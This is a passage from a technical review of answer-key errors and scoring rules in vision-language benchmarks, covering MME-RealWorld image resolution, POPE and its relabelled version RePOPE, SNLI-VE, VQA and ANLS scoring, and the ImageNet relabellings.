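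| Chance of a correct answer on one pass (p) | Chance that one model passes all five rotations | Chance that all 27 models fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (guessing) | 0.03% | 99% |
| 40% | 1.0% | 76% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 42% |
| 60% | 7.8% | 11% |

A question that every model gets right half the time on a single pass would thus have a 42% chance of reaching the judge. These figures exaggerate the effect for readable images, because a model that can read a sign will tend to pick the right option in every rotation. Even so, "all 27 models failed" is much weaker evidence of a fault here than in a single-pass test.

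Rotation cannot explain everything, though, because the diagram and scene-text parts of MME-RealWorld apparently went through the same five rotations, and all 27 models failed only 10% of the diagram questions and 8% of the scene-text questions. The driving and monitoring questions were evidently much harder for small models. The judge also rejected a larger share of the failed questions in these two parts, 86% in each, compared with 53% for diagrams and 65% for scene text. The discard rate was roughly eight times as high for driving as for diagrams, with a factor of about 5.3 coming from the failure screen and 1.6 from the judge.

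### How a sign becomes unreadable

"Too low in resolution" can describe several problems that need different remedies. For example, a speed-limit sign might be 30 pixels wide in a photograph 2,000 pixels wide.

The image file itself may have too few pixels. When the sign is 30 pixels wide, each of its two digits is roughly 10 pixels wide, which most people could probably read. If the car had been three times as far away, each digit would be about 3 pixels wide and nobody could tell a 3 from an 8. No later processing can recover detail the camera did not record, so the benchmark should drop such questions.

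Software may also shrink the image before a model processes it. Resizing the photograph to a width of 768 pixels reduces the sign to 30 × 768/2,000 = 11.5 pixels. About 15% of its original pixels remain, and each digit is about 4 pixels wide. The question may still be sound at the original resolution, so removing it would treat a choice made by whoever ran the test as a flaw in the benchmark.

Finally, the sign may be out of focus, in the dark or behind a tree. It can then be unreadable even at 200 pixels wide, and enlarging the image does not help.

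For the original MME-RealWorld results, Zhang and colleagues had to compress some images to meet the upload limits of commercial models. They list this among the reasons GPT-4o did badly on tasks other than text reading. It scored 22% on perception questions about driving, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Models that accepted larger images generally did better.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of image size directly in *Res-Bench*. They took 1,200 questions with images over 1,344 pixels on both sides and copied each image at twelve sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side. They tested eight models, which are now old. GPT-4o's score rose from 42.3% at the smallest size to 54.8% at 784 pixels, then gained only two more points up to 1,344.

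These averages combine tasks with very different results. Li and colleagues' fitted trend line rises by only about 2 percentage points from the smallest size to the largest for questions about a picture's overall content. For reading text it rises by about 46 points, with a sharp loss below a certain clarity. Tasks involving fine visual detail fell in between, with weak and uneven gains. Poor resolution is therefore a convincing explanation for failures on small signs, but a less certain one for failures on questions about colour, position or movement.

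Li and colleagues also tried doubling the size of small images with software that fills in plausible detail. One model scored 44.5% on images 224 pixels long and 47.3% on the enlarged versions. It scored 53.2% on real 448-pixel versions, so the software recovered about a third of the loss. For anyone checking a benchmark with small versions of its images, going back to the original files is therefore far better than enlarging the shrunken copies.

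### What GPT-5.2 could see

DatologyAI does not report the size of the images it sent to the judge, and OpenAI's documentation does not establish it. OpenAI's models divide an image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and the company shrinks images that exceed a model's patch limit. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Images and vision* guide lists a limit of 1,536 patches for GPT-5.2. Under that limit, a 2,000 × 1,500 image would shrink to 1,408 × 1,056, and the 30-pixel sign to 21 pixels.

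OpenAI's October 2026 version gives the same model a limit of 6,144 patches and a maximum length of 2,048 pixels. The photograph needs 63 × 47 = 2,961 patches, so it would keep its full size. Both versions are later than DatologyAI's work, and it is unclear which limit applied then. Which one applied makes little difference for the largest images, because an image 7,952 pixels long has to shrink to 2,048 or less under either limit, which would leave a 30-pixel object less than 8 pixels wide.

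If an image was shrunk before it reached GPT-5.2, the judge, the model had no good way to detect it. OpenAI warns in its guide that its models do not process image metadata and that images may be resized before analysis. GPT-5.2 could detect that a sign was blurred, but not whether the original file was sharper. OpenAI also warns that its models may give approximate counts and have difficulty with small text and precise spatial positions. Checking the driving and monitoring answers required much the same skills.

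Models may also fail to recognize blur, noise or darkness. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 VLMs, all but one of them open-weight, on 13,500 four-option questions that asked them to identify image distortions. The best model got 61.9% right, compared with 60.2% for individual people and 65.7% for people when they voted. These were mostly artificial distortions with graded severity, and the result may not carry over to GPT-5.2. Still, it suggests that asking a person or model why an image is unreadable is less reliable than asking them to read it.

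GPT-5.2's low-resolution verdict is therefore best taken to mean that the model could not identify the object in the copy it received. That may justify rechecking 1,775 questions, but it does not show whether the original photograph was poor or the copy was unreadable because it had been shrunk.

### What people can read in poor photographs

The best evidence on whether people can read an image comes from VizWiz, an app through which blind people sent photographs to sighted helpers. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), which introduced the app's first question-answering dataset, points out that pictures collected from the web have already passed a human quality check, whereas blind photographers cannot check theirs. Frames from car and security cameras are also unchecked until someone selects among them.

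In 2020, Chiu and colleagues had five crowd workers look at each VizWiz image. The workers could zoom, pan and rotate, and either described the picture or marked its content as unrecognizable. An image counted as unrecognizable if at least two workers marked it that way, and 14.8% of images met this threshold. Blur was present in 71% of these unrecognizable images. Darkness, glare and obstructions were rarer overall, but each made an image unrecognizable just over 40% of the time.

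For comparison, GPT-5.2 gave the low-resolution verdict to 1,015 of the 2,694 monitoring questions, or 38%. Recognizing a whole picture is easier than making out one small object in it, so the higher figure could be right. Task difficulty also matters a great deal within VizWiz. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of how image quality affects product descriptions, cites an analysis of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages, of which only 46% were legible.

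The results from 2020 also bear on how to test MME-RealWorld. Workers disagreed about legibility, and 3.9% of the images labelled as having no flaws still counted as unrecognizable, so one reviewer per question is too few. Standard software for scoring image quality can't replace people either, because an ugly picture can still show what someone wants to know. Chiu and colleagues applied five such methods, and the scores of recognizable and unrecognizable images overlapped too heavily for any of the methods to separate them.

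### A test with full-size crops

A modest experiment could establish how many of the 3,540 removed driving and monitoring questions are truly unreadable. Reviewers would answer 100 random questions from each part, mixed with questions that the judge kept, so that they could not guess its verdict. They would see the answer options but not the key, and could reply "I can't tell". Each question would go to several people under three conditions, with different people in each so that nobody remembers an earlier view:

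- the whole image, at the size that the model or judge received
- the whole image at its original size, with a zoom tool
- a crop around the object at its original resolution, enlarged on the screen

If people can read the sign in the original but not in the reduced copy, shrinking the image made it unreadable, and the question should stay. If they can read it only in the crop, the image is readable but the sign is hard to find, which is a fair challenge for a model. If they can't read it in any of the three conditions, the sign is unreadable, and its size in pixels helps to show why. A sign 8 pixels wide has too few pixels, while one 200 pixels wide is probably blurred, dark or hidden.

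Crops don't work for every question, because a reviewer can't identify "the second car from the left" without seeing the rest of the street, or count objects without seeing the entire scene. For counting questions, reviewers could go through the full-size image in a grid and mark each object they find. If they can read the image easily but agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, they have found a label error rather than a legibility problem.

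DatologyAI could also give GPT-5.2 the same crops. If GPT-5.2 no longer flagged most of the images it had called low-resolution, the originals were adequate and the filter removed too much. This test would be cheaper than the human one but would not replace it, because GPT-5.2 sees the answer key and may find support for that answer in a few blurry pixels.

A benchmark can keep a question even when nobody can read some of the objects in the image. In the 2010s, organizers of contests for text-reading software, notably the ICDAR Robust Reading competitions, had annotators mark illegible words in a photograph as "do not care". The scoring ignored those regions, so reading them didn't affect a program's score, and the rest of the photograph remained in use. The same method would work for the counting questions in MME-RealWorld. If 40 cars are clear and three distant shapes might be cars, a fair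 answer key would accept any number from 40 to 43, and the wrong options would have to lie well outside that range.

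## POPE: what two people found when they relabelled 500 images

The photographs in POPE show everyday scenes, and most are easy to read. Its faults come mainly from the answer keys inherited from COCO. Two people have since checked every key and counted the errors.

### Asking about absent objects

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE to measure object hallucination, in which a model reports objects that are not in the picture. Earlier tests had the model describe an image and then searched the caption for absent objects, but the results depended heavily on the wording of the request. One model's hallucination rate rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when the prompt requested a "brief description" instead of a "short caption". POPE instead uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?"

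The most common version uses 500 images from COCO, whose annotators recorded which of 80 kinds of object appear in each photograph. For every image, Li and colleagues picked three objects that COCO lists, which gives three "yes" keys, and three that it doesn't list, which gives three "no" keys. They made three sets of 3,000 questions. All three share the same 1,500 "yes" questions, but they choose the absent objects differently:

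- random: any three objects that COCO does not list for the image
- popular: the three unlisted objects that are most common in the whole collection
- adversarial: the three unlisted objects that most often appear alongside the listed ones, such as a knife where COCO lists a fork

Popular and adversarial sampling target the kinds of objects that models tend to invent. Li and colleagues found that roughly half of the objects models invented in captions were among the ten most frequent in COCO, and that models also tended to add objects that usually accompany the visible ones. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models they tested, scored 89.3% on the random set, 83.5% on the popular set and 78.5% on the adversarial set.

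These scores are F1, the main measure for POPE. It combines precision and recall, which here describe a model's "yes" answers. Let TP be the number of "yes" answers that match a "yes" key, FP the number of "yes" answers to questions with a "no" key, and FN the number of "no" answers to questions with a "yes" key. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

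The F1 formula leaves out correct "no" answers, so it treats "yes" and "no" unequally. A model that always answers "yes" gets 1,500 true positives and 1,500 false positives, for an F1 of 66.7%. A model that always answers "no" gets 0%, although both are right half the time. This mattered in practice in 2023, when an early version of the model LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every set and still scored 67 to 69%.

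### The new labels

For RePOPE, which came out in April 2025, Neuhaus and Hein had two people look at all 500 images and agree on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous. The "yes" keys turned out to be much worse than the "no" keys:

| Original key | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (the same in all three sets) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
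| "No", popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", average of the three | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Across all 9,000 questions, about 5.5% of the keys were wrong and 9% ambiguous, so the noise was about 14.5%.

Most of the wrong "yes" keys involve something similar or related to the object asked about. COCO labels a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. Wrong "no" keys usually involve objects that are easy to overlook. The annotators missed people in the background or behind glass, chairs hidden behind a tennis player, and a sliver of carrot in coleslaw.

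Ambiguous questions depend on definitions that COCO's annotators applied inconsistently, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear, an airport vehicle as a car, or a motorcycle as a motorized bicycle. Neuhaus and Hein do not report how often their two labellers disagreed before reaching a consensus, so it is hard to know how many of these judgements another pair would agree with.

### Why the errors are lopsided

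COCO's labelling procedure probably explains part of the difference. Eight crowd workers looked at each image, and an object counted as present if any one of them marked it (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014, *Microsoft COCO*). This makes it unlikely that a visible object is missed, but it also means more absent objects are marked as present. If each worker independently marked a given absent object 1% of the time, at least one of the eight would do so 7.7% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸).

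Later stages offered a chance to remove such mistakes. One worker outlined each object and could report that it was not there, and three to five others then judged whether the outline fitted. However, a scooter wrongly labelled "motorcycle" can still have an accurate outline.

A random draw is also unlikely to pick a missed object, because each image has only a few of the 80 objects and roughly 75 are counted as absent. Even if the annotators had missed one object in every image, the draw would pick it only about once in 75 tries, or 1.3% of the time.

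Popular and adversarial sampling make it more likely that the "absent" object is really there. Let p be the chance that an object of this kind is in such a scene, and m the chance that the annotators miss it when it is. Ignoring objects that they marked by mistake, the share of "no" keys that are wrong is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If annotators miss 10% of visible objects, about 0.2% of the "no" answers in the key are wrong for an object present in 2% of such scenes. For an object present in 20% of them, such as a knife on a table with forks, about 2.4% are wrong. These inputs are invented, but the results are close to the measured rates.

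The popular set had slightly more wrong "no" keys than the adversarial set, about 39 compared with about 33, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The adversarial set is worse overall because it has more ambiguous questions. This may be because objects that appear together are often similar. For example, a street scene with a bus prompts questions about cars and trucks, and some vehicles could pass for either.

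### How the ranking changed

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong keys, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open-weight models. Mean F1 over the three sets rose for all but one of them, but by very different amounts. These eight models show the pattern:

| Model | Share of "yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 58.3% | 88.8% (11) | 88.2% (17) |
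| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4) | 91.1% (12) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.9% | 87.9% (13) | 92.8% (5) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

Five of the 17 models answered "yes" to more than half of the original questions, and all five fell in the ranking. The six that answered "yes" least often all rose.

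Label errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 139 of the 1,500 "yes" labels are wrong, as in RePOPE, and all the other labels are right. Two models answer every other question correctly, but one says "yes" to all 139 mislabelled objects and the other says "no". Under the original labels, the first model has an F1 score of 100%. The second has 1,361 hits and 139 apparent misses, so its F1 score is 2,722/2,861, or 95.1%. Correcting the labels swaps the two scores.

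The real models differ less sharply. The published counts imply that InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to about 255 of the 346 questions whose "yes" key was wrong or ambiguous, and InternVL2.5-78B to about 158. The original keys counted all these answers as hits. The smaller model had 156 more hits than the larger one, and about 97 of those extra hits came from these questions.

Ranks make the change look somewhat bigger than it is, because only 1.4 points separated first place from twelfth on POPE. But InternVL2.5-26B still shifted a lot relative to InternVL2.5-78B, from 1.4 points ahead to 2.8 points behind.

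On the random set, relabelling nearly doubled false positives for most models, for example from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B, because 139 wrong "yes" answers in the key became "no", which gave models more chances to report an absent object. Neuhaus and Hein question how reliably the random set can measure hallucination when annotation errors hide about half of the false positives. Many of the added false positives are probably confusions, though, such as calling a scooter a motorcycle, which is a milder failure than reporting a motorcycle on an empty street. On the adversarial set, false positives fell slightly because some of the objects that models had seemingly invented were visible or at least arguable.

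POPE has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, but the random set in RePOPE, the corrected benchmark, has 1,159 "yes" and 1,615 "no". Neuhaus and Hein warn that this imbalance may bias accuracy. It also affects F1, because more "no" questions give a model more chances to produce false positives. A model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 66.7% on POPE but 58.9% on RePOPE's random set.

The new balance of "yes" and "no" questions could therefore explain some of the fall of the "yes"-leaning models. Recalculating F1 from the published counts with equal weight on both kinds of question moves InternVL2.5-26B from 10th place to 8th and InternVL2.5-78B from 2nd to 3rd. Most of the change evidently comes from the labels.

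Better labels do not make POPE much harder. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models still score above 90% both on questions about objects in the image and on questions about absent ones. They recommend adding tests such as DASH-B, which has a similar design but asks about absent objects that are harder to rule out.

### What later papers found

*Mask What Matters* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce hallucination, uses the corrected RePOPE labels for the COCO part of POPE but keeps the original answer keys for two further parts based on other image collections. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) draws its questions from COCO-ReM, a version of COCO that models and human reviewers have corrected. The paper reports that even these labels become less reliable when an image has more than ten objects.

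The RePOPE labels also corrected or removed most of the 234 apparent mistakes that *SpecLook* examined in November 2026. The *SpecLook* system lets a small model answer alone if the model is at least 98% confident and proposes no part of the image for a closer look. The small model answered alone 3,899 times on POPE, and in 3,491 of those cases it answered that the object was absent.

Such a large correction is unsurprising for these answers, because saying that an object is absent counts as a mistake only when the key is "yes", and POPE's "yes" keys are its least reliable. Accuracy on these answers rose to 98.0%, which implies that the corrections also changed roughly 20 answers from right to wrong.

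Errors in the answer keys also made the system's reliability score look worse than it was. The score should rank right answers above wrong ones. With DeepEyes-7B as the larger model, it did so for 80.5% of right-wrong pairs under the original keys and 89.6% under the corrected ones.

An audit from October 2026 counted nearly one question in ten as faulty. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, selected the 340 POPE questions on which at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the answer key. They showed Claude Opus 5.5 each image and question, but not the key or the models' answers, and asked it to mark the object as visible, absent or unsure. Claude contradicted the key on 296 of the 340. A person checked a small sample and confirmed all eight flagged POPE errors that could be decided.

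The 296 questions are 3.3% of POPE. To estimate errors among the remaining 8,660, Mohammad and Younis used a random control sample from POPE and similar question sets, in which the auditor found 5 wrong keys out of 92. Applying that 5.4% rate brings the estimated total error rate to 8.5%, so more than half of the estimate depends on five questions. With so few controls, the true rate among the unselected questions could plausibly be from 2% to 12%, which would put the total between about 5% and 15%.

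Mohammad and Younis describe their result as in line with RePOPE, but the two audits count different things. RePOPE reports 5.5% wrong keys and a separate 9% ambiguous ones, based on two people's verdicts on every question. Mohammad and Younis's 8.5% comes from cases in which one model contradicted the key. The auditor could answer "unsure", but they say that several of the POPE errors are better described as ambiguous, such as a dining table that is mostly under plates. Their figure falls between RePOPE's count of wrong keys and its count of all faults, as expected if it includes some ambiguous cases. Comparing the 296 questions with RePOPE's labels one by one would show how many of them are ambiguous.

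The selection rule finds keys that nearly all models disagree with, so it misses a scooter that both the key and half the models call a motorcycle. Those shared mistakes are the ones that favour models that tend to say "yes".

The rule for deciding whether a model said "yes" can matter as much as the answer key. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) changed one model's adversarial F1 by 6.1 points by changing only this rule.

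### SNLI-VE: labels written for captions

POPE inherited mistakes from COCO. In SNLI-VE, reusing labels made correct ones wrong. The dataset tests visual entailment, that is, whether an image shows a statement to be true (entailment), shows it to be false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Its builders took a text dataset that compared statements with photo captions, replaced each caption with the photo it described, and kept the label.

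A photograph nearly always contains more information than its caption. The caption "A man and woman getting married" leaves open whether the couple is inside a church, so "neutral" was the right label for the statement that they are. Another caption for the same photograph mentions an open-air wedding, which makes the statement false. Extra detail rarely changes an entailment or contradiction label, but it can easily change a neutral one by settling the question the caption left open.

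*e-SNLI-VE* (2020) cites an early estimate that about 31% of the neutral labels were wrong, compared with about 1% of the others. *e-ViL* (2021) found that 38.6% of the neutral labels were wrong in a sample of 535. Its researchers then had three crowd workers relabel each neutral example in the validation and test sets, which changed 39% of them. Since neutral examples made up a third of each set, about 13% of all the labels were wrong. As in POPE, relabelling also made the classes less balanced, leaving only about a fifth of the examples neutral.

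*Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) describes SNLI-VE as the most common dataset for visual entailment, but uses a corrected version in its own experiments. Even careful relabelling leaves a good deal of doubt about the correct labels. *e-ViL* reports that when three of its researchers labelled 100 examples themselves, all three agreed on only 54.

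## VQA v2, ST-VQA and TextVQA: questions with more than one right answer

When careful people disagree about an answer, a benchmark can store several answers. VQA v2 and its predecessor, VQA, do this for short written answers to questions about everyday photographs, and TextVQA does it for questions about writing in photographs, such as shop signs. ST-VQA also has questions about writing in photographs, but it stores only one or two answers and gives partial credit for small spelling differences. DocVQA applies the same spelling rule to scanned documents. All of these rules still reject some good answers, though not the same ones.

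### Credit by agreement

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, had ten people answer each question. A model's answer earns

credit = min(n/3, 1)

where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. Before comparing, the scoring program ignores capitals, punctuation and articles and turns number words into digits. It also averages the credit over the ten possible ways of leaving one person out, so that models and people face the same test.

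Guo prints the ten answers to one VQA v2 question, "What is this man doing?" Two people wrote "dissecting worm", which became the official answer, and two wrote "looking at something". The other six all differed, and included "examining" and "cutting specimen". For "dissecting worm", n is 1 in the two cases that leave out one of its supporters and 2 in the other eight:

credit = 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.6

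By the same calculation, an answer given by one person earns 0.3, an answer given by three earns 0.9, and an answer given by four or more earns full credit. One of Guo's models answered "Examining specimen", which earns nothing because nobody used exactly those words.

Agrawal and colleagues chose exact matching because word-similarity software tends to group "left" with "right". But people also lose points under this rule. They scored 83.3% overall, 95.8% on yes-or-no questions and 72.7% on questions whose answer is neither yes or no nor a number. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (2019) reports human accuracy of 85.0% on TextVQA. Models could score higher than people on both datasets, because they can learn which wording annotators use most often.

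Agreement scoring can also be too generous. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) points out that "yes" and "no" can both earn the maximum score for the same question, for example when five people give each answer.

### Credit by string similarity

The ST-VQA rule comes from Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*. They wanted to distinguish a model that misreads a letter or two from one that picks the wrong text altogether. Let d be the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the model's answer into the stored one, and L the length of the longer of the two. The answer then earns

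s = 1 − d/L if d/L is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise

If a question has two stored answers, only the better match counts. The average over all questions is called ANLS (average normalized Levenshtein similarity). Researchers still use both rules. *Keep Images in Sight* (November 2026), a paper on models that process long inputs, scores TextVQA by agreement and DocVQA by ANLS.

Suppose the stored answer to "Where is this train going?" is "New York" and a model writes "To New York". Three of its 11 characters are surplus, so s = 1 − 3/11 = 0.73. The rule penalizes extra characters much more when the stored answer is short. If the stored exit number is "2" and a model writes "Exit 2", five of its six characters are surplus and it scores 0. For these two questions, Biten and colleagues stored both versions, so either one gets full credit.

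The rule also rewards some wrong answers. One ST-VQA question asks for the price of bananas, and the correct answer is $11.98. A model that answers $11.93 is wrong but still scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains* (2026) avoids this by requiring quantities and dates to match exactly, and other text to be more than 90% similar.

Human scores show most clearly how much the choice of scoring rule matters. In *DocVQA* (2020), people matched a stored answer exactly on 94.4% of questions but scored 98.1% by ANLS, so changing the rule removes about two thirds of their apparent errors.

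### How often people disagree, and why

Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten annotators gave it. By this definition, 41,201 of VQA v2's 214,354 validation questions (19%) have a disputed official answer. Such disagreement does not show that the official answer is wrong. In about a third of these cases, four annotators gave the official answer, so it still earns full credit.

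The rate depends heavily on the type of question. Only 0.2% of yes-or-no questions have a disputed answer, compared with 20% of those that ask for a number and 34% of the rest. The yes-or-no figure is low partly because of how "disputed" is defined. With two likely answers, one of them nearly always gets at least five votes, so even a six-to-four split doesn't count as disputed. For open questions, the measure overstates disagreement, because people who mean the same thing can split their votes between "happy" and "joyful".

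Some disputed questions seem impossible to settle. Ten people gave ten different answers to "Why is the stripe this way on this animal?", including "heredity", "painted" and "birth defect", and the official answer is "photoshop".

Questions about text in photographs are less subjective, but the rates are similar. Biten and colleagues collected ten new answers to each of 1,000 ST-VQA questions, and the majority agreed with the original answer in 84.1% of cases. They report 80.3% for TextVQA.

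The fullest account of the reasons comes from Bhattacharya and colleagues, who asked five crowd workers about each question and counted a reason if at least two of them chose it. They included only questions on which the ten answers were not all identical, about 30,000 from VizWiz and 15,000 from VQA v2. Across both datasets, the workers' most common reasons were:

- ambiguity, for 81.3% of the questions
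- different levels of detail, such as "plane" and "Boeing", for 72.9%
- synonyms, such as "round" and "circular", for 68.3%

Careless or malicious answers accounted for only 1.1%, so stricter control of annotators would remove little of the disagreement. Most questions had three reasons for disagreement at once. When a question is vague, people are unsure how much detail to give, so they write "money", "currency" or "10 dollar bill" for the same object.

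Poor images are a major reason that answers differ in VizWiz but a minor one in VQA v2, where clear images that don't contain the answer are a more common cause. Bhattacharya and colleagues report how well random guessing predicts each reason, a score that should roughly equal the reason's frequency. On this basis, the image lacked the answer for about 22% of the VQA v2 questions they studied.

*Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022) argues that these workers used "ambiguous" too loosely. It uses the word only when annotators answered different underlying questions, and finds that many of the examples labelled ambiguous in 2019 instead lack the necessary visual information. If so, the 81.3% figure overstates how often better wording would help.

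When answers differ only in synonyms or level of detail, the question may be sound and only the scoring rule at fault. Agreement data alone can't show how many points models lose this way.

### How many recorded errors were acceptable answers

In July 2026, Ye, Niu and colleagues measured this loss in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 Vision) on more than 41,000 questions. They also ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on samples of 200 or 500 questions per benchmark.

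A judge model, DeepSeek-Chat, then reviewed about 37,000 answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, to decide whether each meant the same as a stored answer. It was given the question and both sets of text, but not the image. People checked 570 of these cases. They agreed with 97.6% of the judge's acceptances, and the judge had accepted 95.5% of the answers they considered acceptable. A second judge model accepted slightly more answers overall, 33.7% compared with 31.5%, and showed the same pattern across benchmarks.

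The results for the four open-weight models vary widely by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Share of recorded errors that were acceptable | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | 28–48% | 7.5–10.8 |
| TextVQA | 21–32% | 3.4–6.1 |
| DocVQA | 19–46% | 1.4–2.9 |
| InfographicVQA | 7–9% | 1.8–3.7 |
| ChartQA, questions written by people | 7–14% | 2.2–3.0 |
| ChartQA, questions written by machine | 0–4% | 0–0.5 |

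The type of answer explains much of the difference. About 86% of the machine-written ChartQA questions call for a number, a date or a yes or no, which can be written in only a few ways. Almost half of the TextVQA questions require the model to read out some text, and several versions can be reasonable, such as "STOP", "Stop sign" and "The sign says STOP".

The two closed models made so few errors on some samples that their percentages mean little. GPT-5.4 missed nine of 200 DocVQA questions, and the judge accepted seven of those answers. On machine-written ChartQA, the judge accepted two of GPT-5.4's seven errors and seven of Claude's 23, a much higher share than for the open-weight models.

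The judge's main limit is that it treats the stored answers as correct. It can't detect label errors and will normally reject a defensible answer that isn't stored, so the table covers differences in wording but leaves out most true ambiguity. The judge also reviewed only answers the original scoring had marked wrong, so its corrections can only raise a score, even if the original scoring had accepted some wrong answers.

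The ST-VQA figures need extra caution. Ye and colleagues name ANLS as the scoring rule for DocVQA and InfographicVQA, but not for ST-VQA, which introduced it. Their first example of an unfairly rejected answer is "Air France", rejected because the stored answer is "Airfrance". ANLS would score this answer 0.9 if it ignored capitals. If they scored ST-VQA by exact match, part of the 7.5 to 10.8 points comes from using a stricter rule than the benchmark's own. Most of their 26,074 ST-VQA questions must also come from the training set, because the test set has only 4,163. Any model trained on those questions may have learned the expected wording.

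Among the four open-weight models, the correction changed the rankings only on TextVQA and DocVQA. On both, InternVL3 and Llama 3.2 swapped adjacent places and finished within 0.2 points of each other. With only four models, this is weak evidence that label corrections leave rankings mostly unchanged in general. The corrections are also larger than many of the gaps between adjacent models. They average 4.9 points on TextVQA, where the closest two models were 0.3 points apart.

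Prompt wording can affect scores far more than the judge's corrections do. Qwen2.5-VL scored 25.8% on TextVQA when the prompt asked for "a brief, exact answer" and 89.2% when it asked for "only the final short answer". The first prompt led it to write long answers, which the scoring rejected. This was the most extreme case, but it shows that a short-answer score can depend more on whether a model follows the expected format than on how well it reads.

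### What each remedy loses

An ambiguous question is faulty only if its answer key leaves out valid answers. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example "Where are the baby elephants?", to which people answered "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad". If the key contains only "right", the question counts as noise, because models lose credit for the other two good answers.

Estimates of noise for one benchmark can therefore differ widely. DatologyAI's filter removed 0.7% of the VQA v2 questions, while Guo counted 19% of the questions in the same set as having disputed answers. Even if every question that DatologyAI removed was disputed, its filter kept about 96% of the disputed ones.

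Accepting more answers keeps the question as people asked it, but it requires paying ten annotators per question and gives some credit for mistakes that several of them share. A cheaper method uses a program to add equivalent forms of the stored answers. Ye and colleagues tried this, and scores rose by 1.06 points on average without any answer losing credit. Light cleaning of the models' answers brought the gain to 1.34 points, but the two steps together recovered only 17% of the acceptable answers that the judge had found. Most of the others require software that recognizes paraphrases.

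Rewriting the question removes the ambiguity. "On which side of the picture are the baby elephants?" has one answer, and JAMMEval repaired Japanese questions in a similar way. However, the new question tests only one of the original readings, and old scores no longer apply to it. Rewriting also can't help when the image lacks the information needed to answer, as with the question about why the animal has its stripe.

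A judge model handles paraphrases well. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that judge models' scores matched human judgments more closely than VQA's agreement scoring did, though the advantage was small for BLIP, which was already trained to give VQA-style answers. But if the answer key lists only "right", a judge that compares meanings will still reject "on the grass", even when both answers are correct.

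Showing the judge the image might fix that, but the judge could then misread the image. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised test on long documents, withholds the document from the judge for this reason and tells it to treat the stored answer as correct. The paper warns that the new scores are higher than the old ones and not comparable with them. A judge can also be biased or change from one version to the next. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) reduces the risk of bias by accepting exact matches automatically and putting all other answers to a vote of three judge models. The ICDAR organizers avoided judges by writing questions with exact answers.

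Dropping questions is the simplest remedy, and it raises agreement. For AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool models, at least two other people had to confirm that each question could be answered from the image. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) reports that three or more annotators agreed on an answer for 97.7% of the questions, compared with 93.4% in VQA v2. Guo had expected more disputed answers in AdVQA than in VQA v2 but found fewer, 10.5% compared with 19.2%. The check that questions were answerable is a plausible explanation, but Guo offered it only after seeing the result.

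Dropping disputed questions leaves a set that is no longer typical. If VQA v2 has the same mix of question types as the original VQA, dropping every disputed question would raise the share of yes-or-no questions, which are the easiest to guess, from 38% to about 47%. In VizWiz, all ten people gave the same answer to only about 3% of the questions, so requiring unanimity would discard nearly all the questions that blind people had asked.

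## ImageNet: how well failure screens and judge models find wrong labels

Measuring a filter's recall requires knowing which answer keys are wrong across the whole benchmark, including those the filter passed. POPE has this information for only 500 images, but ImageNet has it for the 50,000 images in its validation set, which researchers use for testing. Two teams have relabelled this set since 2020, so anyone can test a failure screen or judge model on these images by counting the wrong labels it finds and misses.

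ImageNet is an image classification benchmark, so the results in this section apply only indirectly to VLM benchmarks. Its images come with class names such as "pier" or "school bus" but no questions, and most models tested on it are classifiers, which pick a class and write no text.

### The two relabellings

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, created the ReaL labels by having crowd workers judge labels that models had proposed. Six models supplied an average of 7.4 candidates per image. If all six agreed with the original label, the team kept it unchecked, which left 24,889 images for people to review. Five workers judged whether each candidate was in the picture. No candidate passed for 3,163 images.

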